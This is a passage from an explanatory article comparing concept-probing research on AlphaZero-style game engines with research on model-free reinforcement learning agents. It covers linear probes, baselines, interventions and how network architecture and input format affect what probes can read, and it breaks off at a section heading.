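# Concept-based interpretability in AlphaZero-style and model-free reinforcement learning agents: why the first have been studied so much more

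## The two kinds of agent and what it means to look for concepts in them

Concept-based interpretability is the study of which human-understandable concepts a neural network represents internally. A concept is a property a person can name and check, such as "this side has two bishops" in chess. The evidence comes from the network's activations, the numbers its units compute on the way from input to output. Researchers have repeatedly applied the approach to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and to engines with the same design. They have applied it much less to agents that learn by model-free reinforcement learning, according to the survey *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

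### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, from the consequences of its actions. At each step the agent receives a state, which describes its situation, and picks an action. The environment responds with a new state and a number, the reward. In chess the state is the position, the action is a legal move, and the only reward comes at the end of the game: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. In an Atari video game the state might be the last few screen images, and the rewards are points earned throughout the game.

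The agent should collect as much reward as possible over time, so the quantity that matters is the return, the sum of all later rewards. Most methods shrink distant rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent gains slightly by reaching the reward sooner.

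A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in state s. A value function, V(s), gives the return the agent can expect from state s onward if it keeps following its policy. Some agents instead learn the value of each action in each state and take the action with the highest value. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks compute these functions because there are too many chess positions or screen images to list in a table.

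A model of the environment is a function that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action. For chess, the rules are an exact model. A model-based agent uses such a function to predict the results of its actions or to generate practice data. A model-free agent has no model to plan with, and adjusts its policy or value function based on its actual experience. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) draws the same distinction. The distinction concerns the agent's design and does not determine what its network learns. *Reinforcement Learning* mentions a theoretical result that an agent able to reach any multi-step goal must have learned a model implicitly, which is one reason to look inside model-free agents.

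### How AlphaZero works

Model-free deep learning came first. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes how a network learned Atari games from raw pixels in 2013. Deep reinforcement learning combined with tree search then produced AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaZero is a simpler, more general descendant of AlphaGo that starts from the rules and random play.

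The first component of an AlphaZero-style agent is a neural network. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write it as $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$. The input s is a position, **p** is a list of probabilities with one entry per move, and v is an estimate of the game's expected outcome. This is a policy-value network, in which one set of weights θ produces both outputs.

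The second component is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a procedure that uses the rules to explore possible continuations before each move. It builds a tree of positions through many simulated lines of play. In each position along a line, the search picks the move with the highest score

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, P is the network's probability for it, N(s,a) counts how often the search has tried it, N(s) is the total count for the position, and c is a constant. Suppose c = 1 and the search has run 16 simulations over three moves (the numbers are invented):

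| Move | Q | P | Visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 12 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.30 |

The next simulation tries move B because the search has already visited move A twelve times, even though A has the better average value (Q). When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates that position once. The network's move probabilities guide later choices from there, and its value estimate updates the Q of each move that led to the position. The policy output therefore controls how widely the search spreads, and the value output lets the search stop before the end of the game.

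When the simulations run out, the search returns its own move distribution, **π**, based on the visit counts. If the search above stopped after the extra visit to B, **π** would be 12/17, 4/17 and 1/17, or about 0.71, 0.24 and 0.06. AlphaZero chooses its move from **π**.

Training closes the loop. AlphaZero plays games against itself, with MCTS choosing for both sides, and records the result z of each game. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss

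$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards the search's, so in the example the probability of A would rise from 0.60 towards 0.71. The third, scaled by its own constant c, keeps the weights small. Because the search looks ahead, its choices tend to be better than those the network would make alone, and the network learns to make them without searching. The improved network then guides the next round of searches. In chess, Silver and colleagues' program overtook Stockfish, the strongest conventional engine of the day, after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps.

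### How a model-free actor-critic agent works

An actor-critic agent also learns a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic). The standard example is A3C, which *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia et al., 2016) tested on Atari games, simulated robot control and 3D mazes. Its network typically has one output for the policy and one for the value, and the two share all earlier layers.

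The agent feeds the current state to the network and takes an action drawn from the policy. After a few steps, it compares the outcome with the critic's estimate of the starting state's value. Suppose that estimate was 0.50, the next three rewards were 0, 0 and 1, and the critic's estimate for the state the agent has reached is 0.40. With γ = 0.99, the estimated return from the start is 0.98 + 0.97 × 0.40, or about 1.37. The advantage is the difference between this return and the critic's original estimate, 0.87. Because it is positive, the update makes the first action more probable in the starting state, in proportion to the advantage. A negative advantage would make it less probable. The update also moves the critic's estimate for the starting state towards 1.37.

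A3C never simulates an action it did not take. Its policy learns from the single action the agent tried, whereas AlphaZero's policy learns from a search that compared many moves in the same position.

The two kinds of agent use similar networks, which take in a state and return action probabilities and a value. *Reinforcement Learning* describes AlphaZero's training objective as an actor-critic loss. AlphaZero's network can also play without search, as Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, which reports a tournament between chess programs. AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move reached an Elo rating of 2470 (Elo is the standard chess scale, on which a 400-point lead means taking about 91% of the points). It reached 1777 with its policy output alone and 1992 with its value output alone. The value-only version still needs the rules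 to look one move ahead, because it chooses a move by scoring the positions that the legal moves lead to. Search therefore adds a great deal of strength, but the policy-only version maps a position directly to a move, as A3C's network does.

Researchers usually probe that network. The best-known study of this kind, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), looks for chess concepts in the network alone, without examining the search's calculations. Search still influences the network, which learned to imitate the move distributions that search produced. Any differences between the two kinds of agent at this level are therefore differences in training and input.

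### Concepts and linear probes

Two older alternatives to concept-based methods explain an agent's behavior without identifying what its network represents between input and action. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that most influence the agent's choice, though several studies have found them misleading. Example-based explanations select revealing states or stretches of play, from which a person infers the agent's habits.

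McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function from the network's input to a number, $c: \mathbb{R}^{d_0} \to \mathbb{R}$, where d₀ is the length of the input. For the bishop pair, c is 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts take graded values, such as a score for how freely the pieces can move. Somebody has to be able to compute the function, or label examples by hand, before the search for the concept can begin. (Sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to split activations into features without labels, are an attempt to avoid this.)

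The usual tool for finding concepts is a linear probe. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a separate linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks. They compared these probes to thermometers because they measure the network without changing it. In ResNet-50, the probes' error in identifying the pictured object fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% near the output.

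Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, extended the idea to concepts of the user's choosing. They collected examples of a concept, such as striped textures, along with random images, and trained a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on the two sets. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. For each picture of a zebra, they then measured whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's "zebra" score. Even a random set of images produces a vector, so they repeated the training, typically 500 times, and rejected concepts whose scores did not differ consistently from chance.

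For the bishop pair in AlphaZero, the work goes like this. Collect positions from human games, compute c for each, and balance the set so that half the positions have the pair. Run every position through the network and record the output of one layer, which in McGrath and colleagues' version is 16,384 numbers (256 for each of the 64 squares). Call that list **z**. Then fit weights **w** and a bias b so that

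$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{z} + b)$$

comes as close as possible to c, where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, to prevent overfitting. Finally, test the probe on positions that played no part in the fitting. McGrath and colleagues rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1.

In a simplified layer with two activations, one equals 1 when the light-squared bishop is on the board, the other equals 1 when the dark-squared bishop is, and each is otherwise 0. Weights of 4 and 4 with a bias of −6 give σ(2) = 0.88 when both bishops are present and σ(−2) = 0.12 when only one is, so the probe is always right with a cut-off of 0.5.

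This procedure does not depend on search or a board, so it would run unchanged on A3C's shared layers if someone could supply the labels.

### Why a probe needs a baseline

The perfect score above is almost no evidence about the network, because AlphaZero's input already contains an 8×8 grid that marks the side's own bishops. A probe on the raw input with a weight of 4 on every square of that grid and the same bias of −6 gives the same answers, 0.88 for two bishops and 0.12 for one. It fails only in rare cases, such as a pawn promoted to a second bishop on the same colour. McGrath and colleagues saw this with piece counts, which their probes could read as well from the input as from any layer. A probe result becomes informative when the concept is hard to read from the input and easy to read from a later layer, because then the network has done some of the computation.

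Baselines for a probe include the raw input and an untrained network. The untrained network is a surprisingly strong baseline. When Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-recognition network before training, its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% on the raw input to 2%.

A third control tests whether the probe has simply memorised its training set. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes Hewitt and Liang's 2019 method, which trains the same probe on randomised labels and subtracts its score from the real one. The difference is the probe's selectivity. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), probes for an object's colour scored at least 0.82 in all six language models, but control probes did as well or better, since there were only about eight colours to choose from. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) guards against another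 error, in which a probe detects the position in a chain of reasoning and predicts the average outcome for that position. Probes on game-playing agents can make the same error whenever a concept becomes more common as the episode goes on.

Most researchers keep their probes linear because a powerful probe could compute the concept on its own. According to Belinkov, Pimentel and colleagues argue instead that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of the information present. They are right about information, but no layer can hold more information about a position than the raw board does, so that measure can never favor a layer over the input. A linear probe measures accessibility, meaning how easily a simple model can extract the concept.

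*Excess Separability* (2026) summarises the consensus that a low probe score shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at that point in the network. McGrath and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a set of activations indicates a capturable queen on any square. The penalty on the probe's weights could lead it to use only the squares where queens are most often capturable, so it would miss the others even though the network represents them all.

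### Why decoding a concept does not show use

A probe's high score doesn't show that the network uses the concept, even if it beats every baseline. The probe is trained separately from the network, and its accuracy depends only on what is present in the activations. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this on language networks. Some of them learned their task from data in which the probed property never varied, so it could not have helped them. Probes recovered the property about as well from those networks as from ordinary ones.

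AlphaZero's design makes such leftover information likely. Each of its later blocks adds its output to its input, so information about the bishops can pass through the layers whether or not the move choice depends on it. A probe may also have learned to detect something that merely correlates with the concept. McGrath and colleagues concede that testing on held-out positions cannot rule this out, because the correlation will usually hold there too.

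The direct test is to edit the activations and see whether the agent's behaviour changes in the way we would expect from the concept. But, as McGrath and colleagues point out, an edit can push the network into a state that no real position would produce, and its computation from there may be incoherent.

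## How uneven the literature is

### What reviewers report

*Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Thomas Bush, 2024) describes the imbalance, citing five studies of AlphaZero-style agents and two of model-free agents.

Four of the five studies concern chess. McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero, and Schut and colleagues (2023) searched the same program for concepts that strong human players lack. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) studied open-source chess networks, and Jenner and colleagues (2024) looked for representations of future moves inside a chess network. Lovering and colleagues (2022) studied an AlphaZero-style player of Hex, a board game in which each side tries to connect two opposite edges. For model-free agents, Bush cites Mini and colleagues (2023), who found where a maze-solving network represents its goal, and Das and colleagues (2023), who turned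 concepts into plain-language explanations. Bush adds that the review is not complete.

Other researchers have made narrower statements that point the same way. In *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) write that matching individual neurons to concepts "remains largely unexplored" in reinforcement learning, which they attribute to the difficulty of defining concepts over an agent's states and linking them to activations. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) list fields in which researchers have used probes. For deep reinforcement learning they cite McGrath and colleagues and a study of Hex by Forde and colleagues (2023), both about AlphaZero-style agents. Two citations in a long review are weak evidence of an imbalance.

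Reviews of explainable reinforcement learning, a field that tries to make agents' decisions understandable to people, hardly mention concept probes. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers 238 papers, none later than 2024, and sorts them by what they explain (a whole policy, a sequence of moves or a single action) and how they explain it. It has no category for concept probes. The closest is a group of three papers that visualise the activations of networks playing Atari games. Its references omit the studies by McGrath, Schut, Lovering, Forde and Mini, although all of them fall within the period it covers.

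Vocabulary may explain part of this. Saulières collected papers from twelve earlier surveys, from their references, and from searches for words such as "explainable", "interpretable" and "transparent", which would be unlikely to appear in the title of a paper on chess knowledge. Reviewers also disagree about categories. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sort methods by whether they explain the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task, and complain that the field has no standard definition of explainability. A different scheme might have included a category for probes, but it would not have added the missing papers. Their absence suggests that the people who probe game engines and the people who explain reinforcement learning agents have had little contact with each other.

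### Counting the studies

The table below lists individual studies, which measure the unevenness better than reviewers' impressions do. It draws on the studies that Bush and Sharkey and colleagues cite, and includes only those on whether or where an agent's own network represents a property people can name. This excludes Das and colleagues, who train a separate model to link states and actions to explanations. It also excludes agents with a concept bottleneck, a layer that forces them to express their state in named concepts, because their designers built the concepts in.

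The table adds four studies of model-free agents from outside those lists. One is Jiang and colleagues' own study. Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) studied agents that play capture the flag in the 3D shooting game Quake III Arena. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) studied OpenAI Five, a team of agents that beat professional players at the video game Dota 2. Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a DRC agent in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent's recurrent network runs several internal steps before each action. The table is not exhaustive, and it probably understates the imbalance because all the additions are model-free.

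| Study | Agent and environment | Source of the labels | Test beyond decoding | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | AlphaZero, chess | Functions from a chess engine and custom code | No edits to the network | No |
| Hammersborg and Strümke | Open-source AlphaZero-style networks, chess | Same approach as McGrath and colleagues | No edits to the network | Yes |
| Schut and colleagues | AlphaZero, chess | No human labels; lines of play the search preferred or rejected | Four grandmasters' scores on puzzles | No |
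| Jenner and colleagues | Leela Chess Zero, chess | Later moves in puzzle solutions | Edits to activations | Yes |
| Lovering and colleagues; Forde and colleagues | AlphaZero-style agents, Hex | Known patterns on the board | Play in prepared positions | Yes |
| Jaderberg and colleagues | Model-free, Quake III capture the flag | Game state from the simulator | No edits to the network | No |
| Raiman and colleagues | Model-free (OpenAI Five), Dota 2 | Later events in the game | No edits to the network | No |
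| Mini and colleagues | Model-free, maze | Researchers' inspection of the network's channels | Edits to activations | Yes |
| Jiang and colleagues | Model-free, Lunar Lander and Blackjack | Ranges of state variables, set by hand | Edits to the input state | Code public |
| Bush and colleagues | Model-free (DRC), Sokoban | The agent's own later moves | Edits to activations | Same design public |

Six of the papers study AlphaZero-style agents and five study model-free agents, a much closer split than the reviews suggest. But the AlphaZero-style papers build on one another. Hammersborg and Strümke repeated McGrath and colleagues' concept detection on different networks and got similar results. Four of the six papers concern chess, so readers can compare different groups' findings about the same concept. Each of the five model-free papers studies a different agent in a different environment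 with its own concepts, and none repeats another's measurements on a second network.

The two groups also represent very different numbers of agents. AlphaZero is a single design that people have applied mainly to a few board games, while model-free methods have produced agents for Atari games, simulated robots, traffic lights, power grids and much else. The five model-free studies therefore cover their field more thinly than the six AlphaZero studies cover theirs.

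### Board games and search arrive together

Sorting the same studies by whether the agent's design includes search and whether it plays a board game reveals a problem in explaining the difference.

| | Board game | Other environment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searches | 6 studies (chess, Hex) | 0 |
| Agent does not search | 0 (1 if Sokoban counts) | 5 (4 if Sokoban counts as a board game) |

Almost every study examines either an AlphaZero-style agent playing a board game or a model-free agent playing a video game. The type of agent is therefore confounded with the domain, so we can't tell which one causes a difference in results. If probes recover more concepts from AlphaZero than from an Atari agent, the cause might be that AlphaZero's network learned to imitate a search. It might equally be that AlphaZero receives the board as an 8×8 grid while the Atari agent receives pixels, or that chess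 has more concepts to look for.

Some existing agents could fill the empty cells. DeepNash, a DeepMind program from 2022, reached human expert level at Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, through model-free self-play and without search. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, learned backgammon by playing against itself. It is less clearly model-free because it used the rules to compare the positions its legal moves led to, much as the value-only version of AlphaZero does.

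In the opposite cell, MuZero learns a model of its environment and runs Monte Carlo tree search on it to play Atari games, chess and Go. Dreamer also learns a model, but uses it to generate imagined experience for training its policy. Bush cites no concept studies of any of these four programs.

Sokoban comes closest to linking the two groups of studies. Its levels are grids of squares with walls, boxes and targets, so the input resembles a chess board more than a screen image, and the DRC agent that plays it has no explicit model to plan with. But it is a one-player puzzle without a strategy literature comparable to that of chess. One study in one borderline environment cannot separate the effect of the game from the effect of the training method. A clean comparison would keep the game and the network the same and change only the training, for example by training one Hex player with search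 and another without it, then running identical probes on both.

Bush cites three studies (Li and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues, and Karvonen) of language models that learned to predict the transcripts of board games. These models neither search nor learn from rewards, but researchers studied their concepts anyway because a transcript determines the position on the board and so supplies a label for every square. This suggests that the board mattered more than the search in researchers' choice of what to study, though it is not evidence about what search does to a network.

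### What researchers did with model-free agents instead

Much research has tried to explain model-free agents, but mostly without concept-based methods. The most popular way to explain a single action is a saliency map, usually drawn as a heat map. Saulières lists 32 works that use one, most of them on Atari games. Fifteen build the map from the weights that an attention mechanism in the network assigns to parts of the image. Ten change the image and observe how the output changes, and seven trace the gradient of the output back towards the pixels.

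In a typical use of the disturbance method, Greydanus and colleagues (2018) blurred a small patch of the screen, ran an A3C agent on the altered image, and measured how much its output changed. They repeated this at every fifth pixel to produce one map for the policy and another for the value estimate. The method needs no labels or theory of the game, so it is far easier to apply to a new environment than a probe.

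Saliency maps proved easy to over-interpret. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020), Atrey, Clary and Jensen turned claims about the maps into predictions and tested them by changing the game. In Breakout, a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and good players dig a tunnel to get the ball behind the wall. Earlier work had taken a bright patch over the tunnel as evidence that agents aim for it. If so, the patch should have moved when Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel sideways, but it often did not. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but do not by themselves explain behaviour, and Bush gives the same advice.

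Their test applies the same standard to a heat map that an intervention applies to a probe, and few explanations of reinforcement learning agents have been tested in a similar way. Only 55 of the 238 papers in Saulières' survey compare their explanations with those from another method.

Zahavy and colleagues (2016) recorded the internal activations of a deep Q-network, a model-free agent that learns the value of each action, as it played Atari games. They reduced the activations to two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar points near each other, and used hand-coded features such as the agent's position to identify the clusters. They found that the network groups game states in a hierarchy. Ben-Zrihem and colleagues (2016) then mapped how play moves from one cluster to another.

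This two-dimensional map comes close to concept-based work because it shows activations alongside human-readable properties. A probe would have gone further by measuring how accurately the activations predict the agent's position in games not used to train the probe. Clusters on the map don't provide that measurement, and reducing thousands of dimensions to two can hide a property that a linear probe would easily detect.

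Other methods do not look inside the network. HIGHLIGHTS (Dan Amir and Ofra Amir, 2018) finds the moments when the choice of action matters most, measured by the gap between the agent's highest and lowest action values, and shows a person the play around each one. Another common approach trains a decision tree to imitate the agent, so that people can read the tree instead of the network; Saulières counts 17 such works. Even a tree that copies the agent's actions perfectly may compute them differently from the network, so it cannot show which concepts the network represents.

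### Why the same networks attract more work

One obvious possible reason is access to the models. DeepMind never released AlphaZero's weights, but anyone can download the networks of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that volunteers built to AlphaZero's design. These networks play far better than any human. Hammersborg and Strümke say they used open-source networks because models like AlphaZero were not openly available. Leela also let Jenner and colleagues study chess at the highest level without working for DeepMind.

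Sharkey and colleagues borrow the term "model organism" from biology, where many laboratories study the same fruit fly so that they can check one another's results. They say an ideal model organism for interpretability would be open source, be representative of other systems and need little compute to run. Researchers could repeat its training from public data, and several copies trained from different random starting points would exist. Leela Chess Zero comes close to meeting several of these criteria. Researchers have not settled on an equivalent among model-free agents.

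Access to public weights cannot be the whole explanation, however. McGrath et al. and Schut et al. studied AlphaZero itself from inside DeepMind, so neither study depended on public weights. Many model-free agents also take little compute to train from scratch. The networks that Jiang et al. examined have three layers of 64 units each, small enough for an ordinary computer. Public weights therefore best explain how researchers outside DeepMind could study AlphaZero-style agents. Lack of access does limit research on large model-free agents. Nobody outside OpenAI could have repeated the study of OpenAI Five, because the company did not release the agent's weights.

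Superhuman players are also attractive to study because they might have something to teach. Sharkey and colleagues argue that an AI system that outperforms human-designed tools probably represents something people do not yet know. They single out Schut and colleagues' work as a promising use of interpretability because it aims at results that would be hard to get any other way. Chess is well suited to learning from a machine because it has centuries of written theory and thousands of professionals who would like to improve. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, was one of McGrath's co-authors.

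Superhuman strength alone does not draw the same attention, since OpenAI Five also beat professionals but the study of it had no comparable line of successors. The difference may be how easily people can state what they hope to find. Chess players already had names for a pinned piece or a weak king, and programs that could detect them. According to *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the need for a ready-made vocabulary or a labelled dataset limits concept-based methods in reinforcement learning generally. Simulators can supply some labels automatically, so the severity of this limit depends on the environment.

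Chess networks also attract further study because a few groups have already built probes, datasets and code for them, which makes the next study easier. Sharkey and colleagues warn that concentrating on a few convenient models can push a field towards methods that work only on those models. Conclusions about reinforcement learning that rest mostly on chess may likewise hold only for chess.

### Whether language models trained with reinforcement learning count

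Developers now routinely train language models with reinforcement learning. They start with a network that has learned to predict human text, then reward it for answers that people prefer or that an automatic checker accepts. The usual algorithms adjust the policy using the rewards its own outputs receive and give it no explicit model to plan with, so the resulting agent is model-free by definition.

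Counting these language models as model-free agents would reverse the imbalance, making model-free agents the most heavily probed. Probes first became popular in research on language, and Sharkey and colleagues describe that work as extensive.

The imbalance between AlphaZero-style and model-free agents is best measured among agents that learn their representations mainly through reinforcement learning, with language models kept separate. AlphaZero and A3C begin with random weights, so any concepts in their networks must have come from playing. A language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing before reinforcement learning begins. If a probe then finds the concept of a pinned piece or a false statement, the most likely source is that text. To attribute the concept to reinforcement learning, a researcher would have to run the same probe on the model before and after that stage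 of training and show that something had changed.

Some robot controllers raise the same difficulty. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) trains linear probes on the activations of π0.5, which takes camera images and instructions and outputs a robot's movements. The controller builds on PaliGemma, a network already trained on images and text, and learned to control robots largely by imitating demonstrations. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) examines the same controller and reports that, on one set of tasks, removing features chosen for matching a concept left its success rate at 93%, while removing features chosen for tracking its motor commands cut success by 14 points. Although these agents act in the physical world, the studies belong with those of language models because neither rewards nor search shaped most of what the agents' networks represent.

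## How inputs, architecture and training affect what can be read from a network

AlphaZero's network keeps the shape of the chess board from its input to its last shared layer, so researchers can match positions in a layer to squares on the board. Many model-free networks don't allow this. One explanation for why researchers probe AlphaZero-style agents more is that their architecture makes them easier to read, but the layers' computations support only part of that claim.

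### The shape of a layer

McGrath and colleagues describe AlphaZero's chess input as a stack of 119 grids, each 8×8. Each of the latest eight positions takes up 14 grids, twelve showing where each side's six kinds of piece stand and two recording repetitions. The other seven grids encode facts such as castling rights and whose turn it is. The input then passes through twenty layers built from convolutions, which compute new numbers for each square from that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Each layer therefore outputs another 8×8 grid, with 256 numbers (channels) per square, or 16,384 in all.

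*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a DRC agent with a similar layout. Its Sokoban levels are 8×8, and each square is in one of seven states, such as a wall, a box or an empty target. Each of the agent's three recurrent layers stores an 8×8 grid with 32 channels.

The Atari network that Mnih and colleagues used for A3C loses the layout of the screen in stages. Its input is four successive 84×84 greyscale frames. Two convolutions, which move across the image several pixels at a time, shrink this to a 9×9 grid with 32 channels. Each grid position covers a patch of 20×20 pixels, which may contain half of one object and part of another. A dense layer then combines all 2,592 numbers into 256 units with no spatial order. One version of A3C adds 256 recurrent units, whose values carry over from step to step, and Mnih and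 colleagues used it in 3D mazes where the agent sees only what is in front of it. The networks that Jiang and colleagues examined take named quantities such as height and speed as input, so they have no grid at any stage.

| Agent | Input | Layer | Numbers in the layer | One position stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | Symbolic, 8×8×119 | 8×8×256 | 16,384 | A square |
| DRC, Sokoban | Symbolic, 8×8×7 | 8×8×32 | 2,048 | A square |
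| A3C, Atari | Pixels, 84×84×4 | 9×9×32, then 256 dense units | 2,592, then 256 | A patch of screen, then no place |
| Deep Q-network, Lunar Lander | 8 named variables | 64 dense units | 64 | No place |
| A3C with memory, 3D maze | Pixels of the current view | 256 recurrent units | 256 | No place |

### What a probe costs

A grid allows a very small probe, because the probe can read one square at a time. Bush and colleagues probed for concepts that assign each Sokoban square to one of five classes, such as the direction from which the agent will next step onto it (up, down, left, right or never). A probe that reads one square's 32 channels needs 32 × 5 = 160 weights, and one that also reads the eight surrounding squares needs 9 × 32 × 5 = 1,440. A probe on a whole AlphaZero layer needs 16,384 weights for a single output and would need 81,920 for five classes.

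Bush and colleagues' probe applies the same 160 weights to all 64 squares, so their 106,600 training states supply about 6.8 million labelled squares, or more than 40,000 per weight. This overstates the amount of independent data, because neighbouring squares and successive states resemble one another and all the states come from 3,000 episodes. Even so, a probe this small can memorise little. McGrath and colleagues trained on 100,000 positions, about six for each weight, and on as few as 50,363 for some yes-or-no concepts. With so few examples per weight, their probe depends on its regularisation penalty to avoid overfitting.

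Probe size depends on the concept as well as on the network. McGrath and colleagues could not simply have used smaller probes, because many of their concepts, such as "this side has two bishops", describe the whole board. A concept such as "the piece on this square is pinned" applies to a single square, and a one-square probe for it in AlphaZero would need only 256 weights.

Small probes have a drawback too, because they weaken the raw-input baseline. A one-square probe on the raw Sokoban board receives only that square's contents, which barely help predict where the agent will go. The same probe on a late layer receives activations that convolutions have already mixed with information from elsewhere on the board. An untrained network with the same layers would show some of this advantage too, so it is a stricter control than the raw input.

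Probes on networks without a grid are small, so probe size is no reason to avoid these networks. A probe on A3C's dense layer needs 256 weights, 64 times fewer than one on an AlphaZero layer, and 100,000 frames would supply about 390 examples per weight. A probe on one of Jiang and colleagues' layers would need only 64 weights. But because these networks' layers have no spatial positions, a researcher cannot ask where a concept is located, reuse one label set across many squares, or edit the representation of one square without changing the others.

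### Convolution makes the grid

Several agents show that the square-by-square layout does not come from search, so the architectural explanation is not specific to AlphaZero-style agents. The DRC agent, for example, has this layout but never searches a game tree. Widening its probes from one square to nine barely raised their scores, although it greatly helped the same probes on the raw board. This suggests that the agent stores information about each square at the matching position.

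The DRC design is unusual, so Bush and colleagues also trained a plainer network, a stack of 24 residual blocks much like AlphaZero's. They trained it with IMPALA, an actor-critic algorithm that uses no search. One-square probes again found concepts at the matching positions, though the researchers call this result preliminary.

An agent can also run Monte Carlo tree search and have no internal grid for a one-square probe to read. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) trained such AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and 7×7 Hex. They flattened each board into a list of numbers (98 for Hex) and fed it to dense layers of 256 units. Silver and colleagues likewise reported that training worked well with many reasonable alternatives to their input format.

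Probes that read a whole layer do not need a grid. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024), which presents a benchmark of tile puzzles that agents solve from images, reports results from linear probes on agents trained with two model-free algorithms, PPO and SAC. Each probe predicted the true arrangement of the tiles from the features the agent computed from an image. Agents whose probes scored higher needed fewer training steps to reach 80% success (a correlation of −0.81). This does not establish that the readable features caused the faster learning, but the probes did work on pixel-based agents.

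Architecture therefore explains why square-level probes and edits are convenient in some networks, but not why researchers ran so few ordinary probes on the others. It also does not distinguish the two kinds of agent, since these methods are just as convenient in a convolutional model-free agent that plays on a board. Bush and colleagues expect the same spatial layout in convolutional Atari agents, but consider it unlikely in the dense networks that usually control simulated robots.

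### What pixels and memory take away

When a network's input is a symbolic board, a few lines of code can compute a concept from it. This is harder when the input is pixels. To label Breakout frames by whether the ball is to the left of the paddle, a researcher needs either a program that finds both objects in the image or access to the variables in which the game stores their positions. If the researcher uses those variables, the label is computed from the simulator's state, not from the network's input.

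The same margin over the raw-input baseline is also weaker evidence of game knowledge in an Atari agent than in a chess engine. AlphaZero's symbolic board input makes the baseline strong for simple concepts. A linear probe on pixels struggles with "the ball is to the left of the paddle", because fixed pixel weights can't compare the positions of two moving objects. A convolutional network that only locates the objects would easily beat this baseline.

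When the inputs are named variables, a simple concept such as "the lander is above 0.5" can be read directly from the input with one threshold. A linear probe on the inputs cannot pick out a middle range, because its output only rises or only falls as a variable increases. Jiang and colleagues define many of their concepts as ranges, such as a horizontal position between −0.25 and 0. A hidden layer that makes such a range linearly readable has done some computation, but only a trivial amount.

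A single image also leaves out information, such as which way the ball is moving in Breakout, so Atari agents usually receive several frames at once. AlphaZero receives eight positions, although McGrath and colleagues say the current one already captures the full state and the earlier ones improve play only marginally. Agents that take pixels as input can still use search. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) describes how MuZero stacks frames, converts them to an internal state and runs tree search on that state instead of on pixels.

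Stacked frames do not help when the relevant event happened hundreds of steps ago. Suppose an agent in a maze passes a door and turns a corner, so the current image no longer shows the door. The agent's recurrent units may still encode that the door is behind it, and a probe can test for this. A baseline trained on the current image is then an unfair comparison, because the image lacks the answer. Beating it shows that the agent remembers something, but not how much it has computed. A fairer baseline would also use the earlier images, or would probe an untrained recurrent network that has processed the same episode.

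Partial observation also means that a probe for an opponent's location could be trained on two different labels. If the opponent moves while out of sight, the simulator records its true location, but the agent can at best represent where it last saw the opponent or where the opponent is likely to be now. A probe may therefore score badly on the true location even if the agent's memory is accurate. This problem doesn't arise in chess because both players see the whole board.

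### Concepts that depend on the agent's own future

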